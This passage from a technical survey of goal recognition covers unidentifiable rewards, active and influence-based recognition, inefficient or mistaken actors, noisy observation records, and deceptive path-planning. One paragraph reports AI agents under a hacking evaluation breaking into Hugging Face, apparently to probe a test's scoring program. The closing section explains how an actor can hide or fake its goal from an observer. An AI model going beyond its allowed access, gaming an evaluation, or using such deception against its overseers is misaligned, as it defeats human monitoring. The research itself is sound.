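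| What the actor wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| To reach C | It takes the best route |
| To stay away from C | It always does what is worst for its own goal |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed habit |
| To make exactly the moves it makes, each for its own sake | It takes whatever pays most at that moment |

All four predict the same moves from every cell, so watching the actor from a new starting point won't tell them apart, though it would tell A from C.

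The formulas from earlier sections also allow the second explanation. In the move-by-move likelihood, the probability of an action depends on β multiplied by Q, the value of that action to the actor. Reversing the signs of both β and Q leaves every probability unchanged, even though the actor now dislikes what it seemed to like. The observer's conclusion that the actor wants C therefore depends on its assumption that β is positive.

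Most people would reject the last three explanations as contrived, and a natural way to justify this is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann tested the idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can be turned into the policy by a very short program, which applies one to the other. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
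2. The "habit" explanation consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code: a planner that ignores its input and a reward function that is always 0. It is therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. The same is true of an actor that values each of its moves for its own sake.
3. Any explanation can be reversed by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner. This takes little extra code, so the actor's true reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

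Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that a preference for simplicity may even count against the right explanation. A realistic account of a person has to include each of their biases and how strong it is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The habit explanation is simpler because it includes none of this detail.

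Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the true explanation is very short. They considered complexity measures that account for running time, and found that these don't solve the problem either.

Mistakes of this kind can be serious. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, then whatever it does to serve the actor's interests will, under some possible reward function, fall short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

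The argument is consistent with people and machines being able to infer goals. People do it all the time, and they often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observed behaviour alone. Goal recognisers have such assumptions built in. A list of candidates that contains only A, B and C excludes "stay away from C", and a positive β excludes an actor that works against its own goals. These assumptions are reasonable for most people and for software designed to reach goals. But a recogniser's success at explaining the actor's moves isn't evidence for the assumptions, because the reversed explanation fits those moves equally well.

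### Whether known rules and payoffs help

The problem is arguably less serious in a game, where the observer knows the legal moves and how each result is scored. If a chess player gives away a queen, an observer who knows that players want to win can explain the move as a mistake or a trap, without considering that the player might want to lose.

Rules do narrow the range of explanations, because they fix what each move leads to and the observer doesn't have to infer it. If the observer also knows that the actor wants the official payoff, only the actor's planner remains to be inferred, and the actor's mistakes are evidence about it. But in that case the observer already knew the goal and did not infer it from the behaviour.

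In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix, the rules and the stakes are known but the goal isn't. Alice is playing Bob at Texas Hold'em. All the shared cards are on the table, and she has a full house of three kings and two tens. She can call or fold, and the hand then ends. Only the two remaining tens would beat her. She can't see 45 of the cards, which make 990 possible pairs, so going by the cards alone, Bob has about a 0.1% chance of winning. However, he has been playing very confidently.

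Alice calls. If she wants money, this makes sense as long as she trusts the odds. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, calling also makes sense, as long as she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two goals are opposites, but Alice is acting rationally in both cases. The observer knows the rules, the cards on the table and the amount at stake, but still can't tell which goal she has, because the rules only determine who gets the money.

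Further observations could help. If Alice could see that Bob had a weaker hand, she would call if she wanted his money and fold if she wanted him to win. This test works because it removes the doubt about what she believes, but it still assumes that she acts to get what she wants. If she always did the opposite, the results would be reversed.

An observer should therefore use known payoffs as evidence when setting its prior over the opponent's goals. In a professional tournament, players who want to lose are rare and don't last long, so the observer can reasonably give "wants to win money" a very high prior. That prior should be lower in a casual game between friends.

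### Goals and beliefs about other agents

Alice's call is ambiguous because an action depends on the actor's beliefs as well as its goals. Many recognisers avoid this problem by assuming that the actor knows whatever the observer knows. That assumption is harder to defend when the outcome depends on what several agents do at once, since each has to guess what the others will choose.

A small game shows how this misleads an observer. Two hunters each decide in the morning whether to go after a deer or a hare. Catching the deer takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. For a hunter who wants the deer, the payoffs are:

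| | Partner hunts the deer | Partner hunts a hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter goes for the deer | 5 | 0 |
| Hunter goes for a hare | 2 | 2 |

If this hunter thinks the partner will hunt the deer with probability q, going for the deer earns 5q on average and going for a hare earns 2, so the hunter will choose the hare whenever q is below 0.4. Another kind of hunter prefers hares and chooses them whatever the partner does.

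An observer sees a hunter set off after a hare. Let r be the observer's probability that a hunter who wants the deer would expect too little of the partner to try for it. If the two goals have equal priors, Bayes' rule gives

```
P(wants hares | hunts a hare)  =  1 / (1 + r)
```

If r is 0.1, the observer can be 91% sure that the hunter prefers hares. If r is 0.9, it can be only 53% sure, which is barely more than before it saw the hunter's choice. An observer that ignores the hunter's beliefs in effect sets r to 0 and becomes certain that the hunter prefers hares. Watching for ten more days won't help if the hunter's expectation of the partner stays the same, because a pessimistic hunter who wants the deer will go after a hare every time.

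The error can also sustain itself when the observer is the partner. It sees the hunter choose a hare, concludes that the hunter doesn't want the deer, and goes for a hare itself. The hunter sees this and becomes more pessimistic. Both may want the deer, yet each keeps giving the other evidence that it doesn't. The partner can find out what the hunter wants by going after the deer first, in plain sight. The hunter will follow if it wants the deer, but not if it prefers hares. If it doesn't follow, the partner loses the 2 it would have earned from a hare.

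An observer can sometimes use evidence other than actions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that Alice's goal would be clear to anyone who could read her procedure. In one version she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, while in the other she estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are bad. Reading the procedure helps only if its labels are accurate, so that a quantity called "chance of winning" is in fact her chance of winning.

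In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The break-in could fit either an attempt to steal the test's answers or an attempt to understand how its scoring program worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand the scoring program. METR, which evaluates AI systems, looked beyond the agents' actions. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and examined transcripts and the agents' messages to one another, although noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed.

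### Choosing where to look

An observer can't resolve the ambiguity between planners and rewards by collecting more behaviour, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the actor would do in every situation. It can reduce the ambiguity that comes from shared early steps, gaps in its observations and uncertain beliefs. In active goal recognition, the observer chooses its own actions to learn the actor's goal sooner. Shvo and McIlraith formalised the problem in 2020, with a method that plans which observations to collect and uses landmarks to eliminate goals. At about the same time, Amato and Baisero studied an observer that must divide its effort between its own task and identifying the actor's goal.

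*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* replaced elimination with probabilities. The observer aims to maximise

```
reward  =  Σg b(g)²
```

where b(g) is its current probability for goal g. This is the probability it can expect to be giving to the true goal. With three equally likely goals it is 0.33, and when the observer is certain it is 1.

Suppose the observer of the grid can place one sensor, which reports whether the actor passes through a chosen cell, and the actor picks a shortest route at random. The expected reward is 0.63 if the sensor is at (3,0), compared with 0.45 at the centre cell (3,3). At (3,0), the sensor detects every actor heading for A, one in 11 of those heading for C, and none of those heading for B. If it detects nothing, the observer can rule out A. At (3,3), it detects only actors heading for C, and misses more than half of them.

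The method in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* keeps a probability for each combination of goal and current location. At every step, it moves the hypothetical actors forward according to its model of their behaviour, then rules out the places where the observer looked and saw nobody. It simulates 100 possible continuations to choose the observer's next move.

In the experiments, the observer moved around grids with obstacles and three candidate goals. It could see only a 5×5 area in front of it and did not know where the actor had started. The actor minimised costs that the observer didn't know, so its routes often looked inefficient. The table shows the percentage of 50 trials in which the observer ended by assigning the true goal a probability above 0.5. The columns give the initial distance between the two agents.

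| Observer | 10×10 grid: 3 cells | 5 cells | 7 cells | 20×20 grid: 3 cells | 5 cells | 10 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random, learns from sightings | 24 | 12 | 18 | 28 | 16 | 12 |
| Searches and follows, learns from sightings | 66 | 46 | 34 | 54 | 24 | 16 |
| Goes to likeliest location, joint probabilities | 82 | 76 | 68 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Plans ahead, joint probabilities | 82 | 70 | 66 | 86 | 60 | 30 |

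The first two observers draw conclusions in the same way, so the difference in their results comes from where they go. Following the actor helped a lot when the actor started nearby, but hardly at all in the hardest condition, where the observer often had trouble finding it. The other two observers also learn from not seeing the actor. When the researchers applied both methods of inference to identical observations, using joint probabilities gave better results in every condition. Much of the advantage therefore came from better use of the evidence rather than better choices about where to look.

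Planning ahead had no clear advantage over going to the actor's most likely location. With 50 trials per condition, most of the differences between the two observers could be chance, but the gap between 30% and 60% in the hardest condition is too large to be chance. The planner's one advantage is that it doesn't need a rule of thumb designed for grids.

### Steering the actor to a revealing choice

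An observer that only watches has to wait for the actor to make a revealing move, but one that can influence the actor may be able to bring that move forward. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built robots that do this. They call a situation a critical decision point if people with different goals would do different things next. To find such situations, the robot predicts the next action under each candidate goal and adds up how much the predictions disagree:

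```
M(s)  =  Σ over pairs of goals g, g′ of  D( next action under g,  next action under g′ )
```

D is a distance between two probability distributions, such as the total variation distance, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. If the only possible goals in the grid are A and C, and the actor again picks a shortest route at random, the distance at S is 0.5, because an actor heading for C is equally likely to go right or up. At (5,0) it is 0.86, because six out of seven actors heading for C would turn up. An observer that could see the actor only once would learn more at (5,0) than at S.

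The first experiment was a cooperative cooking task with 30 recipes, including several kinds of pasta, salad, smoothie and stew. A simulated person and a robot took turns, one action each, and only the person knew the recipe. The robot looked up to four actions ahead. It preferred actions useful for many recipes, such as fetching a spoon, and it gave ten times as much weight to how informative the person's next action would be. Fetching the spoon is unlikely to be wasted, and it leaves the person with fewer general-purpose steps, so they soon have to do something specific to their recipe.

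The recipes took 18.7 steps on average when neither agent wasted any. The table shows how many extra steps the pair needed with each method.

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steering towards critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Choosing actions that change the robot's beliefs the most | 7.02 |
| Steering towards critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
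| Updating beliefs and helping with the likeliest recipe | 11.0 |

The robot that steered using the history usually made its last wrong guess about halfway through the recipe. The robot that tried to change its beliefs as fast as possible often committed to specific ingredients too early, and in one demonstration it fetched an onion for somebody making a smoothie. The comparison with the method in the last row may be less fair than the others, because that method looked only two actions ahead and Ghose and colleagues had adapted it from a setting where both agents act at the same time. The 9.46 extra steps show that steering isn't enough by itself. Whether an action is revealing depends on what the pair has already done, and the robot that ignored the history fetched combinations of items that no recipe uses.

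The second experiment was a game of hide-and-seek in which a robot had to work out which of six to eight routes a hider was following. The hider ran away if it saw the robot, then went back to its route. The robot therefore showed itself to drive the hider towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight to watch which way the hider went. In all four simulated environments, this robot caught the hider sooner than both a robot that explored at random and one that simply chased.

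With physical robots, it needed 27 time steps on average to make a capture, compared with about 66 for exploring and 51 for chasing. These results are less direct than the kitchen results, because Ghose and colleagues measured the time to capture, not how often the robot identified the right route.

Neither experiment used outside participants. The simulated people were programs that followed the same kinds of recipes and routes the robot had been given, and one of the researchers played the human in the trials with physical robots. Ghose and colleagues also assumed that people make no mistakes and never change their goal, and in the kitchen neither agent could wait or repeat an action. The experiments therefore show that steering works when the robot predicts the person correctly. A person puzzled by the robot's choice of a spoon, or a hider who notices that the robot is herding it, might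 respond in a way the robot had not predicted.

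## When the observer is wrong about the actor or the evidence

An observer may be unable to tell two goals apart even when all its assumptions are true. A false assumption can do more harm, because the observer may become confident of a goal the actor doesn't have, and further observations may only increase that confidence.

### Actors that waste effort

Suppose an actor in the grid takes 40 moves to reach (3,1), when four would have been enough. With the likelihood exp(−βΔ) and β = 0.5, the observer reaches the same posterior as for an actor that went straight there:

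| Moves taken to reach (3,1) | Extra cost for A | Extra cost for B | Extra cost for C | Posterior of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 38 | 42 | 36 | 0.71 |

The 36 wasted moves add the same amount to every goal's extra cost, so they cancel out when the observer compares the goals. The same cancellation let Masters and Sardina rank goals without knowing the actor's route. But the observer ranks C above A only because it assumes that the actor prefers short routes, and the wasted moves are good reason to doubt that.

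The 2010 likelihood of Ramírez and Geffner does worse, with C's posterior rising from 0.61 after four moves to 0.71 after 40. Masters and Sardina (2019) proved in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* that the leading goal's posterior rises whenever a detour adds the same cost for every goal. The likelihood is 1/(1 + a), where a = exp(βΔ). The 1 in the denominator reduces the leading goal's score the most, because that goal has the smallest a. As wasted moves accumulate, every a grows and the 1 stops mattering, so the leading goal's posterior rises.

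A formula that Vered and colleagues proposed in 2016 has a different fault. It divides the cost of the best plan for a goal by the cost of the best plan for that goal that fits the observations. The longer an actor wanders, the more the formula favours the goal furthest from the start. If an actor in the grid wandered for 40 moves and ended on A, A would score 6/40 = 0.15, but C would score 12/46 = 0.26.

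To correct these faults, the observer needs to measure wasted effort without knowing the goal. Masters and Sardina give the example of a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is a waste of effort if the cook is making eggs, but it may be exactly right. If the cook gets out a frying pan, peels potatoes and opens a can of soup, some of that effort is wasted whichever dish is the goal. Their rationality measure therefore judges the actor by the goal that makes it look most efficient:

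```
RM  =  maxg  (cost of the best plan for g) / (cost of the best plan for g that fits the observations)
```

The measure is 1 if the behaviour is optimal for at least one candidate goal, and it falls towards 0 as the actor wastes more effort. Masters and Sardina then use it to set β:

```
β  =  RM^γ
P(g | O)  ∝  P(g) · exp(−βΔ)
```

The designer chooses γ, which controls how quickly confidence falls. An actor that goes straight to (3,1) has a measure of 12/12 = 1, so β is 1 and C's posterior is 0.88. An actor that takes 40 moves has a measure of 12/48 = 0.25. With γ = 2, β falls to about 0.06, and the posteriors are 0.39 for C, 0.34 for A and 0.27 for B.

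Masters and Sardina applied the formula to an actor that zigzags among three goals in an 11×11 grid. The table shows the probability of the leading goal at five successive points on the path.

| Leading goal | 2010 likelihood, β = 1 | Self-adjusting formula, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| third | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| second | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| first | 0.995 | 0.60 |
| third | 0.61 | 0.36 |

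An observer using the 2010 likelihood would be almost certain of the first goal, then of the third, and later of the first again. An observer using the self-adjusting formula would change its judgment of the most likely goal just as often, but would be confident only at the beginning.

The formula never changes the order of the goals, so it can't correct an observer that ranks the wrong goal first. It also can't restore lost confidence. If the actor that took 40 moves to reach (3,1) then walked straight to C, the observer would give C a probability of only 0.51 when the actor arrived. Masters and Sardina left this problem to future work. The result also depends on the units of cost. Counting each move as two half-moves would leave the rationality measure unchanged but double Δ, and C's posterior after a direct walk to (3,1) would rise from 0.88 to 0.98.

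The 2019 paper supports its formula with proofs and worked examples but does not test how often the formula identifies the right goal. The 2021 journal version, *Expecting the unexpected*, notes that the faults in the older formulas may become noticeable only when the actor is highly irrational. The correction may therefore make little practical difference for mildly inefficient actors.

### Inefficient motions that people recognise quickly

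If observers recognised goals by assuming that actors move efficiently, the most direct motions should be the easiest to interpret. Berkovitz and Parush tested this with a robot arm that moved towards one of two equidistant targets. Thirty people each saw 14 motions in random order, seven to each target, ranging from a straight line to a pronounced curve. They had to press a key for the target as soon as they could, and were allowed only one guess.

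For each target, people were quickest with the motion that stayed furthest from the other target. That motion was the straight line for one target and the least efficient curve in the experiment for the other. People were slowest with motions that began like a motion to the other target, even though they saw only one motion at a time.

*Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* (2022) compared these response times with the points at which several algorithms settled on the right target. Three cost-based methods, including the 2010 formula, settled at identical points, and these points explained only 39% of the variation in people's response times. For one target, the algorithms always settled quickly, while people's times varied from motion to motion.

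The paper's explanation is that people remembered motions from earlier in the experiment and compared new ones with them. Its own algorithm combines such a library with the assumption of efficiency:

1. If the observed motion matches a known one, that known motion scores 1.
2. Otherwise, the algorithm imagines the arm continuing to the nearest point on the known motion and then taking the shortest path to the target. The score is the length of the direct path divided by the length of this imagined one.
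3. Each target gets the score of its best-matching known motion, and the algorithm scales the scores to add up to 1.

This algorithm explained 69% of the variation with all 14 motions in its library, and 80% when the motion being observed was left out. But each comparison uses only 14 averages from a single task, and nobody tested directly whether the participants had formed such a library.

The finding is stronger evidence that people don't infer goals the way cost-based methods do than that those methods are inaccurate, since the cost-based algorithms often settled on the right target early. It does show that a path's efficiency is different from how clearly it reveals the goal, because a long curve can reveal the goal early if it leads away from the alternatives. An observer that has seen an actor's inefficient habits before can also use them to infer its goal. *GRAIL* did this, and for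 most suboptimal actors it scored higher at goal recognition than a method trained only on rewards.

### Actors that plan only a little way ahead

Under the rationality measure, wasted effort is a reason to be less confident, but a mistake can also be evidence of the goal. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in a maze of doors, keys and gems, where each key opens only one door. An actor that wants the blue gem uses its first key on a door that takes it closer, without noticing that it should have collected two other keys first. It can no longer reach the gem. A recogniser that compares the costs of successful plans would rule out the blue gem, because no successful plan includes this move. A person would conclude that the actor wanted the blue gem and made a mistake.

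Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that the actor plans in stages:

1. It picks a random limit on how many states it will explore.
2. It searches for a plan until it reaches the limit, with some randomness but a preference for states that seem likely to lead to a short plan.
3. It carries out the partial plan it has found, then plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

The Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) algorithm keeps a sample of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When the actor moves, SIPS gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move. It extends a plan only when the actor reaches the end of it or departs from it, so it doesn't need a complete plan for every goal in advance. It also replaces poor hypotheses and can bring back a goal that it dropped too early.

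In a pilot study, eight people judged the actor's goal at several points along ten trajectories, six of which included detours or failures. SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with their average judgements, compared with 0.51 for a baseline that assumes the actor usually takes the best action but sometimes slips at random. In one trajectory, the actor picked up a key, then turned back for another. The likelier goal then changed from the yellow gem to the blue one in both people's judgements and SIPS's probabilities. The baseline still gave the yellow gem a higher probability because it treated turning back as a series of slips.

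The next table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the trajectory. The last column shows results for a version of the baseline that was given the test trajectories in advance, so it could concentrate on the relevant states.

| Problem | SIPS | Baseline | Baseline with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 0.53, 0.56, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.42, 0.92 | 0.42, 0.44, 0.86 |
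| Doors, keys and gems, 3 goals | 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44, 0.60, 0.80 |
| Spelling with blocks, 5 goals | 0.78, 0.84, 0.91 | 0.42, 0.49, 0.56 | 0.73, 0.80, 0.96 |
| Network intrusion, 20 goals | 0.65, 0.87, 0.87 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.94, 1.00, 1.00 |

The ordinary baseline did badly in the three larger problems mainly because its calculations hadn't finished. The version with advance access was better than SIPS in all four problems by the last measurement, even though it made the simpler assumption about mistakes. The table therefore shows that SIPS is practical and often recognises goals early, but not that a more realistic model of planning always gives better answers.

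SIPS also had an advantage in those tests, because the inefficient actors planned exactly as it assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested it on actors that did not. After three quarters of each trajectory, SIPS identified the goals of five human players 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time with the blocks. With simulated actors that used a cruder estimate of how far they were from spelling the word, its accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the actors behaving almost randomly, which would make their goals hard for any method to infer.

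### Actors with other costs or beliefs

An actor can also plan perfectly but with different action costs from those the observer assumes, or with mistaken beliefs about the world. Most recognisers rule this out by assuming that the actor and observer share one model. Masters and Vered point out that when they don't, as when a machine watches a person, the observer needs a separate model of what the actor believes.

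Suppose somebody wants coffee and walks to a café that closed last week, then crosses town to another one. An observer that knows about the closure, and assumes the walker does too, sees a pointless detour. The rationality measure would fall, which would give the observer at least some warning.

In other cases the observer gets no warning that it is wrong. Suppose an actor in the grid is heading for A but believes that the bottom edge is blocked between S and A. It goes up one cell, right along the second row, and down at the end. Until the last move, its path is a shortest route to C. With β = 2, an observer that assumes the actor knows the edge is clear gives C a probability of 0.98 all the way to (6,1), one move from the actor's real goal. The rationality measure stays at 1, so the self-adjusting formula doesn't reduce β. An actor that dislikes walking along the edge would mislead the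 observer in the same way.

The repair is to infer the goal and the belief together:

```
P(g, b | O)  ∝  P(O | g, b) · P(g) · P(b)
```

Here b is what the actor believes about the environment, and the observer works out which plans would look best to an actor with that belief. If there is a one in five chance that the actor thinks the edge is blocked, C's posterior at (3,1) is 0.82 instead of 0.98. The observer still favours C but keeps the true goal as a serious possibility.

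Considering more beliefs makes this method less decisive, because almost any route can look sensible for almost any goal if the actor holds a suitable belief. The observer therefore needs evidence about the belief other than the route itself, such as whether the actor could see the edge or when it was last there. If the actor's costs may differ from those the observer assumed, the observer can estimate them from routes the actor took when its goal was known.

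### Goals that change

The usual Bayesian update assumes that the actor has had the same goal throughout, so evidence for an old goal can make the observer slow to recognise a new one. Suppose a hunter is after either a stag or a hare, and a move towards either animal is three times as likely if that animal is the goal. An observer starts with a probability of 0.9 for the stag. The hunter makes five moves towards the stag, then switches to the hare. It must make eight moves towards the hare before the observer considers the hare more likely. If the observer had allowed a 10% chance of a change of goal before each move, two moves would have been enough.

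An observer that meets the same actors repeatedly can update its beliefs at two speeds. Huang and colleagues do this in their Hierarchical Opponent modeling and Planning method (HOP). An episode is one round of the game. Within an episode, HOP applies Bayes' rule after each action, with likelihoods from a neural network trained on past episodes. Between episodes, it revises b(g), the probability for goal g with which it starts an episode:

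```
new starting b(g)  =  α · old starting b(g)  +  (1 − α) · [1 if g was the goal last episode, otherwise 0]
```

A smaller α gives recent episodes more weight. With α = 0.8, an observer might start an episode 90% sure that another agent will hunt a stag. If it then sees the agent hunt a hare every time, it starts the next three episodes 72%, 58% and 46% sure. The within-episode update corrects the belief during a hunt, and the between-episode update reduces the error at the start of the next one.

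The within-episode update doesn't allow for a change of goal, so it responds to one with the same delay as in the hunter example. HOP limits the effect of this delay by inferring near-term goals, such as which animal an agent will catch next. It also takes account of the agent's goal in the last episode when it sets the starting belief for a new one, but it doesn't carry over the belief it built up move by move during the last episode.

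Huang and colleagues tested HOP in games with four agents. In the hunting games, a stag is worth 10 but needs at least two hunters, who share the reward, while a hare is worth 1 and needs only one hunter. In the snowdrift game, everybody gains 6 when a drift is cleared, but those who clear it split a loss of 4. HOP trained with copies of itself, then played 2,400 steps with three unfamiliar agents. It chose its moves by sampling possible goals for the other agents from its beliefs and planning against each sample.

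The table shows average rewards over the last 600 steps, on a scale where 0 is the worst method's reward and 1 is a reference agent's. The "fixed" agents always hunt the nearest hare or never clear snow. The "learning" agents, trained with an algorithm called LOLA, may change their strategies. During training for the one-stag game, they switched between hunting stags and hunting hares.

| Game and other agents | HOP | Same planner, no goals | A3C, no opponent model |
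|---|---|---|---|
| One stag, fixed | 0.51 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| One stag, learning | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Two stags, fixed | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Two stags, learning | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Snowdrift, fixed | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Snowdrift, learning | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

HOP's largest advantages over the same planner without goals came when it played with the learning agents in the one-stag and snowdrift games. When it played with the fixed hare hunters, it wrongly expected at first that they would probably hunt stags, because its own copies had done so in training. Both updates corrected this belief, but HOP still earned only about half as much in the one-stag game as A3C. A3C, an ordinary reinforcement learner, did better because it had already learned to hunt hares.

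When Huang and colleagues removed parts of HOP, they found that the between-episode update was crucial for adapting to agents with fixed goals and the within-episode update was crucial for adapting to agents whose goals change, so an observer that doesn't know which kind of agent it faces needs both.

### A goal that isn't on the list

An observer that considers only A, B and C divides all its belief among them, even if the actor is going to (3,6), halfway along the top edge. Suppose the actor walks right three times and then up six times. With β = 0.5, the observer gives C a probability of 0.71 when the actor is at (3,1). That probability rises to 0.95, its highest value on the walk, when the actor reaches its real goal at (3,6).

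The rationality measure again gives no warning, because the whole walk lies on a shortest route to C. The measure can help when the missing goal calls for actions that suit none of the candidates. In the kitchen example, heating the oven is no use for making eggs, potatoes or soup. Masters and Sardina class this as irrational, but the cook may be making a pie. The observer should be less confident in either case, though the measure can't distinguish an inefficient cook from a gap in the observer's list of goals.

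The observer could add "something else" as a candidate goal, but it would then have to specify how likely each action is under that candidate, which is difficult without knowing what that goal is. The addition also wouldn't help much in the grid, because C already explains every move. The first clear evidence against C is the actor's stop at (3,6), which a method that counts only moves ignores.

People seem to handle this by inventing new candidates. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* describes an earlier study by Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka in which people watched a motion that led directly to a place they might not have considered, and then proposed that place as a new goal. Few recognisers can do the same. SIPS can bring back a goal it dropped, but only from its original list, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this finite list a limitation. Huang and colleagues report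 the same limitation in HOP, which needs somebody to define the possible goals for each environment.

### Missing and false observations

Even a correct model of the actor is of little use if the record of its actions is wrong. Rabkina and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents*, compared three recognisers that handle the record differently:

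- PANDA-Rec, the 2018 recogniser of Höller and colleagues, looks for a plan that begins with exactly the observed actions.
- Elexir-MCTS treats actions like words in a sentence and applies grammar rules to them. Some rules need only a short run of actions, so a gap doesn't necessarily defeat it.
- RAGeR, which the paper introduces, looks for the known task most similar to the observed actions and replaces those actions with the task. It repeats this until it arrives at a goal.

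The first tests used the computer game Minecraft, where an agent was trying to obtain one of several foods. Rabkina and colleagues either removed actions from the record at random or replaced the objects in them, so that a potato the agent had picked up might be recorded as a carrot. The table gives F1 scores.

| Recogniser | Original record | 25% of actions removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 75% of objects replaced |
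|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA-Rec | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Elexir-MCTS | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| RAGeR | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.69 |

PANDA-Rec and Elexir-MCTS both require each object to be of the right type, so a single wrong object can stop them from recognising anything. RAGeR needs only a partial resemblance. It improved slightly as actions disappeared, plausibly because most of the actions were common to several goals, so random removal tended to leave a clearer signal.

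RAGeR was much weaker on Monroe, a set of disaster-relief problems with ten goals. With a complete record, it scored 0.41, compared with 0.92 for Elexir-MCTS and 0.88 for PANDA-Rec. Rabkina and colleagues suggest this is because RAGeR always commits to the closest match and never reconsiders. But when they removed a quarter of the actions, Elexir-MCTS fell to 0.23 and PANDA-Rec to 0.27, while RAGeR stayed at 0.41. With a quarter of the objects replaced, the other two scored below 0.03, worse than random guessing.

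No recogniser was best in every condition, so the choice depends on how reliable the record is. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each recogniser needs input knowledge in a different form. Rabkina and colleagues tried to give all three the same information but couldn't guarantee that they had done so.

Gaps in the observed actions can also appear without a faulty sensor. PANDA-Rec scored a perfect 1.00 when given a Minecraft agent's plans, but 0.73 when given the actions the agent carried out. Agents in Minecraft pick up items automatically when they walk near them, so the agent often skipped an action in its plan. A recogniser that performs perfectly on planned actions may therefore do much worse on executed ones.

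One way to tolerate errors is to let the observer treat some observations as mistakes. In 2016, Sohrabi and colleagues did this by penalising a candidate plan for each observation that doesn't fit it and for each action in the plan that the observer didn't see. This works when the record is faulty, but Masters and Sardina found that it creates a bias against the most distant goal when the actor is merely inefficient. A wandering actor's moves fit none of the goals, so every goal receives about the same penalty for observations that don't fit. The most distant goal has the longest plan and so the most unseen actions, which gives it the largest total penalty.

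## Opponents that hide or fake their goals

An actor that knows about the observer can cause errors on purpose. It can hide its goal by behaving in a way that suits several goals, or fake one by making a false goal look the most likely. Theorists of deception call hiding "dissimulation" and faking "simulation".

In the grid, an actor heading for C can hide its goal by walking along the bottom edge, because A looks just as likely until the actor turns the corner. An actor heading for A can pretend to be heading for C by going up one cell, right along the second row and down at the end, which takes two extra moves. An actor in the previous section took this same route because of a mistaken belief. The observer can't tell the two actors apart, so with β = 2 it again assigns C a probability of 98% when the actor is one move from A.

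### When a step deceives

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, turned goal recognition round to measure deception. An actor's step to position n is deceptive if the observer then considers some other goal at least as likely as the true one:

```
P(true goal | n)  ≤  P(g | n)    for some other candidate goal g
```

If the two probabilities are equal, the actor is only hiding its goal. If the false goal has the higher probability, the actor is also faking, and the difference between the two probabilities measures how well.

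The actor that walks along the bottom edge to C takes twelve steps. With equal priors and the simplest cost-based likelihood, the first six are deceptive because A and C are tied at each cell from (1,0) to (6,0). The seventh step, up to (6,1), puts C ahead, and C stays ahead until the actor arrives. The deception doesn't lengthen the route, which is one of the shortest to C.

Whether these steps hide the goal or fake a false one depends on the observer. The 2010 likelihood ranks A above C along the bottom edge, so the same steps fake A to an observer that uses that likelihood.

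### The last deceptive point

The last deceptive point of a path is the position after which the true goal leads all the way to the end. Masters and Sardina measure how far along it is by the progress the actor has made:

```
progress at n  =  d(start, goal) − d(n, goal)
```

Counting steps would be a misleading measure of deception, because an actor could add steps by circling a false goal for hours without getting any closer to the true one.

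On the bottom-edge route to C, the last deceptive point is the corner at A, where the actor has covered 6 of the 12 moves to C. No other route stays deceptive closer to C. The formula in an earlier section gives the distance within which a goal is certain to rank first. That distance is 6 for C and 0 for A, so an actor bound for A can keep its goal hidden until it stops.

Unlike worst-case distinctiveness, which describes an environment, the last deceptive point describes a single path. Reducing worst-case distinctiveness can help an actor that fakes its goal. In the redesigned grid, an observer that assumes shortest routes will infer that the goal is C after seeing a move up and then a move right. An actor bound for A can make those two moves and come down later, so the redesign lets it mislead the observer sooner.

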